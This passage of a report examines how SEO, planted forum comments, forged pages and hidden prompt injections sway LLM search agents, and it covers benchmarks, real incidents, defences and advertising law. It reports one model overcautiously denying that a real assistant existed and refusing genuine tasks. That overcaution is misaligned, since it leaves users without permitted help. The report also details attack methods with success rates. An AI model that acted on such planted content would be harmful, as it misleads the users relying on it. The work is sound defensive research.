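| **Persistence** | As long as the page ranks | Often more than a year | Until someone removes or outranks the text | Until the developer retrains the model |
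| **Legality** | Usually legal if it doesn't deceive buyers | Depends on the effect: a prank may be legal, theft is not | Depends on the content: fraud is illegal, many falsehoods are not | Unclear unless it involves fraud or a break-in |
| **Visible signs** | The page may look like any good page | Usually hidden from people, but often obvious in the code | Few, since the text reads normally | None on any page the agent reads |

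The most important difference for defence is that prompt injections are easier to detect than search engine optimization. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code, where a filter can look for commands. A filter has much less evidence to use when a page calls a chair the best on the market, because honest reviewers write that too.

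### SearchGEO: claims against commands

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tested both kinds of text on the same agents. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question asks for advice that could include a product or service. For every question, the researchers chose a brand for an imaginary attacker to promote.

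Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and once under each of six attacks. That makes 308 cases per model, of which 264 are attacks. The attack success rate is the share of those 264 in which the agent recommended the attacker's brand, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were:

- **Hidden instructions:** a page contains commands to the agent that a visitor can't see.
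- **Hidden facts:** the same hidden places contain invented evidence instead of commands.
- **Misleading snippet:** the extract in the search results makes a claim that the page itself doesn't.
- **Forged authority:** one page imitates an institution.
- **False consensus:** three pages that look like different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, each support the brand without mentioning one another.
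- **Citation chain:** a page that seems authoritative supports the brand, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both.

The first four attacks replaced the top search result, and the other two replaced the top three.

Three of the six attacks rarely worked. On average, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time, misleading snippets 1.2% and hidden facts 2.4%. None of the three exceeded 4.5% on any model, except hidden facts on Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows success rates in percent for the other three attacks and for all six together, with the most often swayed model first.

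| Model | Citation chain | False consensus | Forged authority | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.9 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.0 | 45.5 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 52.3 | 18.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4 | 34.1 | 22.7 | 20.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.5 | 29.5 | 25.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 40.9 | 29.5 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
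| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.5 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | 37.2 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 13.4 |

Each rate for one attack on one model comes from 44 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Small differences between cells could be chance, but the gap between hidden instructions and the three attacks in the table is too large and consistent to be chance.

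The success rate also leaves out answers that moved toward the attacker's claim without recommending the brand. When the citation chain failed, the answer still shifted noticeably in 15% of cases.

### Why claims got through

Developers train models to ignore commands in retrieved text, and a command on a web page is easy to recognize because it doesn't belong there. But an agent that ignored every claim about a product would be useless as a search tool, because those claims are what it is searching for. It has to decide which claims to believe, and a forged page gives it false reasons to believe the claims on that page.

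SearchGEO's averages exaggerate this difference somewhat, because the attacks differ in more than whether they contain a command. The hidden instructions were on one page, in places a visitor can't see, while the false consensus appeared openly on three pages. Hidden facts are a fairer comparison because they were in exactly the same places as the hidden instructions. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden facts succeeded on 18.2% of questions, compared with 2.3% for hidden instructions. On most other models, both rates were at or close to zero, so removing the command helps the attacker only if the model treats the hidden text as evidence.

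In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of false consensus rose from 39% with one planted source to 55% with two and 77% with three. (The 72.7% in the table comes from the main test of the same attack.) Repeating one source up to three times made almost no difference, and neither did its position in the results. The agent seems to have discounted copies but accepted different-looking pages as independent. By the earlier formula for correlated sources, three pages that share one author's error count as only one, so a reader who knew their origin would have been no more convinced by three than by one.

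The two most resistant models apparently resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged that the planted pages might be coordinated, and based its answers on other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on information from its training.

That explanation fits a smaller test on a subject where a model has less prior knowledge. The researchers asked which add-on "skill" to install in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and planted three sources that recommended a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Across three such assistants, it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it was overcautious and rejected OpenClaw or its genuine skills in eight of ten cases with ordinary search results. So a low attack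 success rate on familiar subjects, such as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8%, may be a poor guide to the rate on new ones.

### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary SEO

An optimized page can affect an answer only if the agent reads it. The overall chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(page reaches the agent) × P(success | page reaches the agent).

SearchGEO sets the first factor to 1 by putting the planted pages at the top of the results. If a company's page reached the agent in 20% of relevant searches, the rate for forged authority would fall from 14.2% to 2.8%. False consensus needs three pages near the top. If that happened in 2% of searches, its rate would fall from 24.8% to 0.5%. The 20% and 2% are invented, but any realistic values would lower the rates substantially.

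The planted pages also differ from most marketing. An honest company's blog carries the company's name and doesn't imitate a medical institute. The company seldom prepares a news report and a forum post to confirm its claims, although the GEO firms that post through many accounts come close to doing so.

Other differences could make ordinary pages more persuasive than SearchGEO's. A model may already know an established brand and trust it more than an unfamiliar one. Real companies can also keep adjusting their pages for months, while SearchGEO's attacker had to use fixed texts. Even then, many of the recommendations ordinary pages win would do no harm, because the product would suit the user. SearchGEO is good evidence about which kinds of text sway an agent, but we can't use it to estimate how often commercial pages mislead one.

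### Advertisements and misinformation in SafeSearch

SafeSearch, the main benchmark by Dong and colleagues, covers five types of risk: advertisements, misinformation, biased content, prompt injection and content meant to produce harmful output. The researchers call the first three "non-adversarial" because people may publish such content without intending an attack. The benchmark has 60 cases for each type. In each case, the researchers added one unreliable page to real search results and checked whether the agent's answer contained the intended error.

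They ran most of the tests in September 2025 and tested the Claude 4.5 models in November. In the simplest set-up, the model received results from one search for the user's exact question. The deep-research set-up split the question up and could search in several rounds. The table shows the average success rates, though the deep-research average covers fewer models.

| Set-up | Advertisements | Misinformation | Prompt injection |
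|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 65.3% | 72.9% | 55.3% |
| Deep research | 42.2% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

In both set-ups, advertisements and misinformation succeeded more often than prompt injection did, but the gap was much larger in deep research. With GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate of prompt injection fell from 88.9% to 9.4% in deep research, while that of misinformation fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%. Because this pattern appeared within a single model, the different sets of models can't fully explain it. Perhaps the model carries a false claim forward in its notes from one round to the next, while a command stops working once the model has summarized the page.

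The success rates are high partly because the researchers kept a case only if the small model Qwen3-8B gave the bad answer with the planted page and avoided it without the page. This selection raises the rates for every type of risk, so comparing the types is more informative than any single rate. The label "non-adversarial" also needs some care, because an AI model designed each page, including those with advertisements, around a particular bad outcome, whereas a real advertiser would design its page to make a sale.

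### Short comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need a website if an agent reads pages where anyone can post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study, tested this on three open-source research systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and canceling a subscription. When a system retrieved a chosen page, the researchers' software added about 13 words promoting something that didn't exist. The researchers posted nothing on real sites.

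| System | Altered page reached the system | Report named the product (all runs) | Report named the product (runs that received the page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last column, 38–51%. Over all runs, the rate was 22–37%. Unlike SearchGEO, this study didn't force the page into the results, so its middle column depends partly on whether the page was retrieved. But the researchers chose the page that each system had retrieved most often in earlier runs, and an outsider could only guess which page that was.

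They also added the words to the search engine's short extract, whose contents a person commenting on a long thread can't choose. In a second test, they added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering up to three pages per topic. The planted text was at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, yet 18–31% of all reports named the invented product.

Results varied with the subject. When the systems received the altered page, they recommended a made-up roadside assistance service in 45–100% of runs but a made-up cryptocurrency investment in only 0–30%. On a more diverse set of 460 supplement questions, Co-STORM named a made-up compound in 10% of its reports.

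The researchers did not attack commercial products, because they would have had to post false content on the live web. They could only count how often the products cited user-generated content. It made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) of those cited by OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini therefore uses pages that a stranger could alter, but the study did not test whether it would repeat a planted sentence. OpenAI's product may also read such pages without citing them.

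One of the planted texts told readers looking for Mexican food near Austin to choose an invented restaurant. A satisfied customer could write almost the same sentence about a real one. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang points out that a forum can't ban people from recommending restaurants just because an AI system might repeat the recommendation. The weakness doesn't depend on an attacker, because an agent that gives so much weight to one stranger's sentence will repeat an honest diner's unusual opinion as readily as a paid promotion.

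### Businesses that inject prompts

Some companies go beyond persuasion and give the model commands. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested the effect of such commands in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. In early 2024, they made web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real ones by brands such as Nikon. Bing recommended the fictitious cameras 34.0% of the time, and 59.4% after the researchers added hidden commands to the pages, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The researchers had to tell Bing to search their site because the pages didn't rank well on their own. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

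Nestaas and colleagues also had up to four sellers attack at once. Each seller got more recommendations by attacking, whatever the others did, but when all of them attacked, each did worse than if none had. In the earlier game between two sites, total traffic stayed the same and the sites wasted only what they spent on optimizing. Here the total number of recommendations also fell, so the user lost as well.

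Real businesses have since tried similar methods. Google searched a public archive of web pages for injected prompts and reported in April 2026 that some instructed AI assistants to promote one business over others. An automated SEO tool seems to have written one of the more elaborate prompts. The number of prompts in Google's malicious category, which covers data theft and destruction but not SEO, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

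Microsoft (2026) described a version it calls "recommendation poisoning", which targets an assistant's memory. Companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their sites. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled prompt that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses. Sellers of tools for this practice advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

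These prompts don't reach assistants through search, since a user has to click a button. Microsoft didn't measure how many assistants changed their recommendations, and it reports that the effect varied between products and over time. Still, the cases show that companies with the same motive can use different methods. A company that hides a command behind a button and one that ranks itself first on its blog both want more sales, but only the blog post leaves the agent free to judge the claim.

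### Cloaking, phishing and propaganda

Cloaking can deceive agents as well as search engines. In October 2025, the security company SPLX demonstrated this with a website for a fictitious designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, but AI agents received a page accusing her of sabotage, and ChatGPT's Atlas browser and Perplexity repeated the accusation. A user who opened the cited page to check it would have seen only the portfolio. Khodayari and colleagues point out that cloaking also limits their crawl, which would miss any prompt that a site shows only to particular agents.

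Phishing pages imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2025, the security company Netcraft reported that when someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo bank login page, the top link it gave was a fake page hosted on Google's free website builder. The phisher used the reputation of a large domain, as companies do in parasite SEO. But unlike a furniture seller, who can profit from a sale that also pleases the buyer, a phisher profits only by harming the user.

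Propagandists use the same channel for political ends. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that the ten chatbots it tested repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems.

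Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later in 2025 in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited the network in 8%. The citations came mainly in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources covered, so they blamed data voids rather than a flood of articles.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard asked about specific false claims and phrased some questions as though the claims were true. Such questions are more likely to lead the chatbot into a data void. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will cover many obscure subjects. SearchGEO suggests that volume alone has little effect once a page has reached the agent, because copies of one source added almost nothing. Publishing the same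 article under several names might have more effect if the agent mistook the names for separate sources.

A better test would compare false claims the network published 10 times with others it published 1,000 times, with the same number of reliable pages about each claim. If the chatbots repeated both equally often, flooding would be a poor explanation. Either way, how often chatbots repeat a claim can't show what its publisher intended.

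### Whether "adversary" is the right word

In computer security, an adversary is someone who studies a system and adapts to its defences. Commercial publishers can collectively have the same effect, even if none of them studies the system. Many publishers try different wordings, some of those wordings rank higher in search results, and other publishers copy them.

Suppose that how strongly different wordings sway a model follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten random wordings will be about 1.5 points above average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. The gains shrink, but when sites copy the best wording, the next round of variation starts from there. After several rounds, the leading pages may contain phrases that exploit a model's weaknesses, although nobody set out to find any. GEO firms that query AI systems and revise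 their clients' pages do the same search deliberately and much faster.

But this process selects for sales and not for harm, and the two often diverge. Suppose a chair maker earns $50 if a customer keeps a chair and loses $80 on shipping and repairs if the customer returns it. If the chance of a return is *p*, the maker's expected profit is

50(1 − *p*) − 80*p*,

which is positive only while *p* is below 38%. The maker has no wish for an agent to recommend the chair to someone who will almost certainly send it back. It would still welcome a buyer with a 30% chance of returning it, even if a rival's chair would suit that person better. Its interests match the user's only in part, whereas a phisher's don't match them at all.

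Rival companies also contradict one another. In SearchGEO's false consensus, all three sources supported one brand. In an ordinary search, three companies would each put their own brand first in their lists, and an agent that counted first places would find a three-way tie. This disagreement protects the user's choice between brands but not the decision whether to buy at all. Chair makers, for example, all have a reason to say that an old chair is bad for your back, so they have no reason to contradict one another about it.

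Finally, an attacker can pick the question on which a wrong answer would do the most damage, while a company picks the questions that bring in the most buyers. Companies might therefore have no reason to cause an agent's worst possible mistake.

Computer scientists have a formal model for this middle ground. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues describe a decision maker who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. An applicant with features *x* can change them to *x*′, and chooses the change that maximizes

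*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f*(*x*′) is what the applicant gains from the decision and *c* is the cost of the change. The decision maker knows that applicants will do this, and looks for the rule that will most often give the right answer about their original merits. An applicant who would be accepted anyway changes nothing. An adversary in the strict sense would instead choose whatever made the decision maker's mistakes as costly as possible.

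Suppose an agent scores product pages, and a product deserves a recommendation if an honest page about it would score at least 5. A recommendation is worth $200 to the seller, and each extra point costs $100 in optimization, so sellers will pay for up to two points. If the agent recommends every page that scores at least 5, it will recommend products that deserve only a 3. If it raises the cutoff to 7, it will again recommend only products that deserve at least a 5. But a seller whose honest page scores 5 will now have to spend $200 to get a recommendation the product already deserved.

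The higher bar works only while optimization costs every seller the same. If AI tools cut one seller's cost to $50 a point, that seller can buy four points, and its product passes with an honest score of 3, while a small manufacturer that doesn't optimize is rejected with a 6. The agent can't correct for this by moving the bar, because it sees only the scores, not what each seller spent on them.

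The model fits sellers who improve the presentation of their own products. It fits less well when sellers attack a rival's product or pose as independent customers, because they then change the evidence about someone else or invent new applicants. Real publishers also have to guess the rule. Even so, the model suggests how to test agents for unintended pressure. Testers should let publishers adapt to each new defence, as they would with an adversary, but reward them for sales rather than damage. They should also let rival sellers compete for places in the search results. They can then compare what the agent buys with what would have suited the user best.

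## Defences in search engines, agents and law

A defence against optimized pages has to keep working after publishers adapt to it. Search engines can demote a page before any agent retrieves it. An agent that still retrieves the page can give less weight to what it reads, and regulators can punish the publisher after the harm is done.

### Google's rules on volume and borrowed reputation

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced rules against three practices that had become more popular: mass-producing pages, parasite SEO (covered by the rule on site reputation), and buying expired domains and filling them with pages of little value. An example of the third is putting casino content on a former elementary school's site.

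Google uses automated systems to find violations, and its staff sometimes review a site. For site reputation, the reviewers try to determine whether the host really controls the content. They compare the page's design and quality with the rest of the site, look for a responsible author or editor, and check whether the same text appears elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an article with links to a marketplace for CBD oils. The article names no author or editor, no menu links to it, and its text duplicates the marketplace's. Google would probably penalize that page but leave alone a news site's cooking section with affiliate links, written by a freelancer whom the site names and supervises.

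These criteria measure editorial control, not accuracy, so a carefully edited but false review could pass. A publisher that fails them can also move its content. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving it to another established site might break the rule again, but that moving it to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to be a problem. The content then loses the ranking advantage of its old host's reputation but stays on the web. Forums and press-release services are exempt from this rule, though Google's rules on spam links and spam posts still cover them.

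Google's clarification of May 2026 brought AI responses under these policies and widened the general definition of spam. Schwartz shows in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the definition now covers manipulating Google into "featuring content prominently" as well as ranking it highly. The new wording suits AI answers better, because a page can shape an answer without being near the top of the results. But the definition covers only Google Search, so users of other assistants benefit only if those assistants draw on Google's results.

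Google began a spam update under the clarified policy in June. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* casts doubt on Google's ability to stop manipulation at its source, and cites the Cornell Tech finding that one planted comment can change a recommendation. A search engine that demotes spam sites can hardly demote all of Reddit because of one sentence in a thread.

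### Why ordinary self-promotion is hard to class as spam

Google's spam rules don't mention self-promotional listicles. A list on a company's own blog isn't third-party content, and one list isn't mass production. If the company's logo is at the top of the page, it isn't hiding anything from human readers. Google could argue that the list is an attempt to manipulate AI responses, but the same argument would apply to any product page that calls its product the best in the hope that an assistant will repeat the claim. A rule against praising your own product would apply to most commercial sites.

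The number of self-promotional lists on a site gives Google a clearer signal to act on. Ray examined more than 40 sites whose search traffic began to fall around January 20, 2026. Many had published hundreds or thousands of articles that ranked their own brand first. The losses were heaviest in the folders that held these lists, and at many sites they later spread to the whole domain. Most of the sites had also mass-produced AI-written pages or comparison pages, so she can't tell how much the lists contributed. Shopify, which once had over 100 such articles by her count, now seems to be removing many of them. Reducing the number of biased lists may be the most a volume rule can achieve, since a company could still keep a few.

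### Cited but not recommended

Ray also measured whether Google's AI Overviews still recommend the companies that write these lists. She chose 100 questions from business software buyers, such as "best help desk software", and collected the answers from April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026. Eighty produced an AI Overview. Those answers cited 323 self-promotional lists, and in 224 cases (69%) the answer did not recommend the company that wrote the list.

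One answer about help desk software cited a list in which Pylon ranked itself first. The answer left Pylon out and recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which Pylon's list also recommended. In the categories Ray checked, the recommended brands usually had far more links from other sites than the companies that were cited but not recommended.

Ray believes that Google has changed how it treats such lists, though she says it is hard for an outsider to know. Her figures don't establish a change, because she gives no separate results for the three dates and none from before April. Google may instead favor well-known brands, which would produce this pattern without any special treatment of self-promotion.

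The 69% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a category has 40 companies and an answer recommends five. A company chosen at random would be left out 87.5% of the time, so one left out only 69% of the time is recommended more often than average. Its list may have helped, or the company may already have been better known. To find out which, someone would have to remove some companies' lists at random and see whether Google recommended those companies less often. The results cover only Google and business software.

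If Google does rely on a brand's reputation elsewhere, this defence harms small companies. A new firm with an excellent product has few links and little coverage, so Google would leave it out along with the firms that deserve to be excluded. Publishers can adapt by buying mentions on other sites, which are harder to recognize as advertising than a company's own blog.

### The European dispute over site reputation

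The European Commission opened its investigation of Google's site-reputation rule in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act. The act restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reported that Google offered to settle in May. Google lifted the rule's manual penalties for European users at the end of August.

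A Commission spokesman said Google's rule had "unfairly penalised publishers", according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). By contrast, *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, counts the change among the law's drawbacks and gives the example of a respected medical site that hosts a poor page about online casinos. A news site's sponsored section and that casino page both use the host's reputation to earn money, so a rule strict enough to stop the casino page will sometimes penalise the sponsored section too.

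Google's replacement in Europe may be better targeted. Google normally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain. In Europe it can now drop that assumption for a section of outside content and rank the section on its own merits, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages. This removes the section's unearned advantage without penalizing it further. It works slowly, however, because the section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals immediately. The Next Web notes that the August change didn't affect the algorithms that do most of the ranking.

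### Checking who owns a page and who copied whom

An agent can score the source of each page it receives and give more weight to reputable ones. But a good score for a site is weak evidence about a single page, as it is with TrustRank, the method that spreads trust from vetted sites. A crude preference for institutions can also help someone who imitates one. Chen and colleagues at KAUST, who built the SearchGEO test, also ran three models inside the default set-up of the assistant OpenClaw. The success rate of forged authority, where a page poses as an institution, fell on two models but rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers did not find out which part of the set-up caused the rise.

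An ownership check is cheaper and better suited to self-promotion. Suppose three companies publish these rankings:

| Publisher | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | D | B |
| B | B | D | C |
| C | C | D | A |

If the agent counts first places, A, B and C tie. If it first removes each company from its own list, D comes first in all three. The agent can still use each company's page for facts such as its prices.

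The check is easy when shopify.com ranks Shopify first, but harder when the list is on the site of a parent company, an affiliate or an agency. Companies could also adapt by agreeing to rank each other second, or by leaving their strongest rival off the list.

Checks on independence test whether pages that agree have a common origin. By the formula for correlated sources, ten pages that share most of their errors provide little more evidence than one. Chen and colleagues recommend tracing where claims come from and checking whether sources merely cite one another, but they did not test such a system. They also point out that a publisher needs only a few coordinated pages, while the agent has to repeat the checks for every question.

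### Warnings in the agent's instructions

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. SearchGEO's warning prompt ranks kinds of evidence in five tiers and instructs the agent to check that a domain is genuine, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The table shows attack success rates in percent without and with this prompt.

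| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 2.3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Hidden facts | 18.2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Misleading snippet | 2.3 → 0 | 2.3 → 0 | 4.5 → 0 |
| Forged authority | 27.3 → 25.0 | 22.7 → 18.2 | 25.0 → 4.5 |
| False consensus | 72.7 → 54.5 | 34.1 → 13.6 | 29.5 → 6.8 |
| Citation chain | 65.9 → 68.2 | 61.4 → 45.5 | 45.5 → 25.0 |
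| **All six attacks** | 31.4 → 24.6 | 20.1 → 12.9 | 17.4 → 6.1 |

The prompt stopped every attack that relied on hidden text or a misleading snippet. It was much less reliable against visible claims, especially on Gemini, where the citation chain worked about as often as before (one more success out of 44 cases). The rule about independent sources may be part of the problem, because an attacker can satisfy it by planting three different-looking pages.

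In their SafeSearch tests of September 2025, Dong and colleagues found that reminding agents that some websites might be unreliable was largely ineffective. A filter worked better. GPT-4.1-mini judged each page before the agent saw it, which caught 44.2% of the planted pages and cut the attack success rate by about half on the two agents tested. Most of the pages it caught were not well disguised, because nobody had designed them to be, so a publisher who studied the filter would probably get more pages past it.

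GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognize many bad pages when that was its only task, yet it often relied on such pages while answering a question. Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much either. Chen and colleagues asked a separate GPT-5.4-mini judge to rate how credible the agents' answers about consumer technology seemed, without telling it about the attacks. It gave answers that recommended the attacker's product 0.30 out of 1, while the models that had written those answers gave them 0.61.

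### Searching again

More searching helps if it brings in pages from outside the original campaign. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini in a simple agent with a search tool. When the model decided when to stop, the planted page succeeded about 74% of the time, whether the limit was three, six or nine searches. When the researchers forced it to use every search, the rate fell to 50% with three searches, 44% with six and 37% with nine.

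The test favoured this defence because the planted page appeared only in the first search, and every later search returned ordinary results. On the real web, a company that has published pages on many variations of a question may appear in every search. If only a product's maker has described it, further searches lead back to the maker. Nine searches also take more time and money than one, and most of that is wasted when the first page was reliable.

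The number of searches doesn't explain why some models resist attacks better than others. In SearchGEO, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and recommended the attacker's brand in 9.1% of attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 searches and never recommended it.

### What training can teach

Developers have trained models not to follow commands in web pages, and test results reflect this training. In SafeSearch, GPT-5 running in the same kind of agent resisted every prompt injection but was still misled by some of the other content.

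Training a model to distrust commercial claims is harder because many of them are true. Developers would need examples in which they knew whether the product suited the user, and the right answer would change when the product changed. A company can also get its product chosen with accurate text that leaves out its rivals' advantages. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that systems trained to criticize the pages they retrieve may remove false statements but don't reveal that a seller paid for the true ones.

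Protection also varies with price. In SearchGEO, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were misled more often than their makers' larger models, but the small GPT-5.4-mini did better than every other model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper tier may unknowingly get less protection, and they want basic source checks in every tier.

### The cost of suspicion

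SearchGEO's test with software "skills" for OpenClaw shows that too much suspicion can make a model reject genuine information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fabricated skills. But when it got only genuine search results, it denied in eight of ten tasks that OpenClaw or its skills were real, and it gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini, which had accepted all ten fabricated skills, answered all ten of these tasks sensibly.

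Claude's caution depended partly on how much harm an action could do. In four of the tasks, the researchers replaced the action with a harmless one, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking automatically. Claude then stopped denying that OpenClaw was real, but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It made no such denials in small tests with another assistant, Hermes, and with ordinary developer tools. OpenClaw itself seems to have triggered the denials, perhaps because Claude had little information about it.

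Counting only successful attacks favours Claude, while counting only completed tasks favours GPT-5.4-mini when there is no attack. SearchGEO's main results are similarly incomplete because they don't show whether the warning prompt also made agents reject good products.

### When a stricter filter loses more than it saves

The right amount of suspicion depends on how common bad pages are. Let *b* be the share of retrieved pages that are bad. A filter removes a share *t* of the bad pages and wrongly removes a share *f* of the good ones. If a bad page does *H* times as much damage as the loss of a good page, the filter is worth using when

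*btH* > (1 − *b*)*f*.

Dong and colleagues classed 4.3% of their sample of Google results as probable content farms, so this example uses *b* = 0.043. Their filter caught 44.2% of planted pages. The other numbers in the example are invented: the filter also removes 5% of good pages, a stricter version catches 80% of bad pages but removes 25% of good ones, and *H* is 5. The table gives the results for 1,000 pages, with the net benefit measured in good pages.

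| Share of bad pages | Filter | Bad pages removed | Good pages removed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Mild | 19 | 48 | +47 |
| 4.3% | Strict | 34 | 239 | −67 |
| 20% | Mild | 88 | 40 | +402 |
| 20% | Strict | 160 | 200 | +600 |

When 4.3% of pages are bad, even the mild filter removes more good pages than bad ones, but it is still worth having because a bad page does more damage than the loss of a good one. The strict filter is worse than no filter at that rate. It removes 15 more bad pages than the mild filter, but also 191 more good ones. When 20% of pages are bad, the strict filter is better than the mild one. With these assumptions, it becomes the better choice when about 10% of pages are bad.

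The value of *H* varies too. An agent that installs software or spends money should accept more false alarms than one that suggests a film. Losing a good page matters little when nine others give the same facts, but it can matter a lot for a niche product with only one page. A single false page is also most likely to succeed on subjects with few pages, so the agent has strong reasons both to filter those pages and to keep them.

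Giving less weight to one claim on a commercial page is often better than removing the page. A desk maker's page may be the only source for a desk's height but a poor source for whether the desk is the best on the market.

### What the law says about hidden advertising

US and European law already prohibit many of the covert practices in this business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Its guidance requires advertisers to label paid content, and people who endorse a product to reveal payment or other ties to the seller. Its 2024 rule bans fake consumer reviews and prohibits companies from presenting a review site they control as independent. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

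The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear, sellers who pose as consumers, and false consumer reviews. A search service also breaks the rules if it accepts payment for a higher ranking without saying so.

Sellers who secretly post as ordinary users on Reddit would probably break both sets of rules. Shopify's rankings of online-shop software probably break neither, since Shopify publishes them under its own name. A company may say it prefers its own product, as long as it doesn't invent evidence.

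It is less clear how these rules apply to text that only a machine reads. They protect consumers, and an agent isn't one. If a page contains a false test result and an agent repeats it to a buyer, the claim has still misled a consumer, and a regulator could make a good case against the publisher. Disclosure is harder, because a publisher may put "Sponsored" in an image at the top of an article, where any person would see it but an agent that reads only the text would not. The agent's user then never learns about the payment, although the publisher has disclosed it in the usual way. The rules could reasonably hold the publisher responsible, or the company that runs the agent, or neither.

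Wording that only exploits a model's tendencies is even harder for the law to address. If a lamp maker rearranges true facts in a product title and agents buy more of its lamps, no one has told the consumer anything false. The EU's ban on hidden payments for ranking covers payments to the search service, not fees to a GEO firm. Commissions that a shop pays to an agent's operator seem closer to what the ban is meant to cover, if a purchase by an agent counts as a search result.

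Heavy penalties can deter covert advertising even if regulators catch very little of it. If a fake review earns a seller $100 and the penalty is $50,000, a 0.2% chance of punishment wipes out the expected profit. But even a large penalty has little effect if the seller is in another country or has closed its company by the time anyone investigates.

### Labels and audits for AI answers

Wen and colleagues propose extending advertising law to the answers that AI search products give. These products would label an answer when one of its sources has a commercial tie. To avoid false alarms, the label would depend on clear signals, such as an affiliate code in a link, a tag that marks a link as sponsored, or a machine-readable funding statement. The label would include a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong.

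The paper also answers the objection that labels will be unreliable and will reduce trust in accurate pages, arguing that uncertainty is a reason to keep the label narrow rather than omit it. This is fair, but the proposed signals come largely from publishers who disclose their ties. A site that tags its sponsored links would get a label, while a rival that leaves out the tag would look independent. The paper warns that companies gain by hiding their motives, and the label could add to that gain unless regulators also punish missing disclosures. It would also miss most self-promotional lists, since a company needs no affiliate code to praise its own product, so it would have to be paired with a check of who owns the site.

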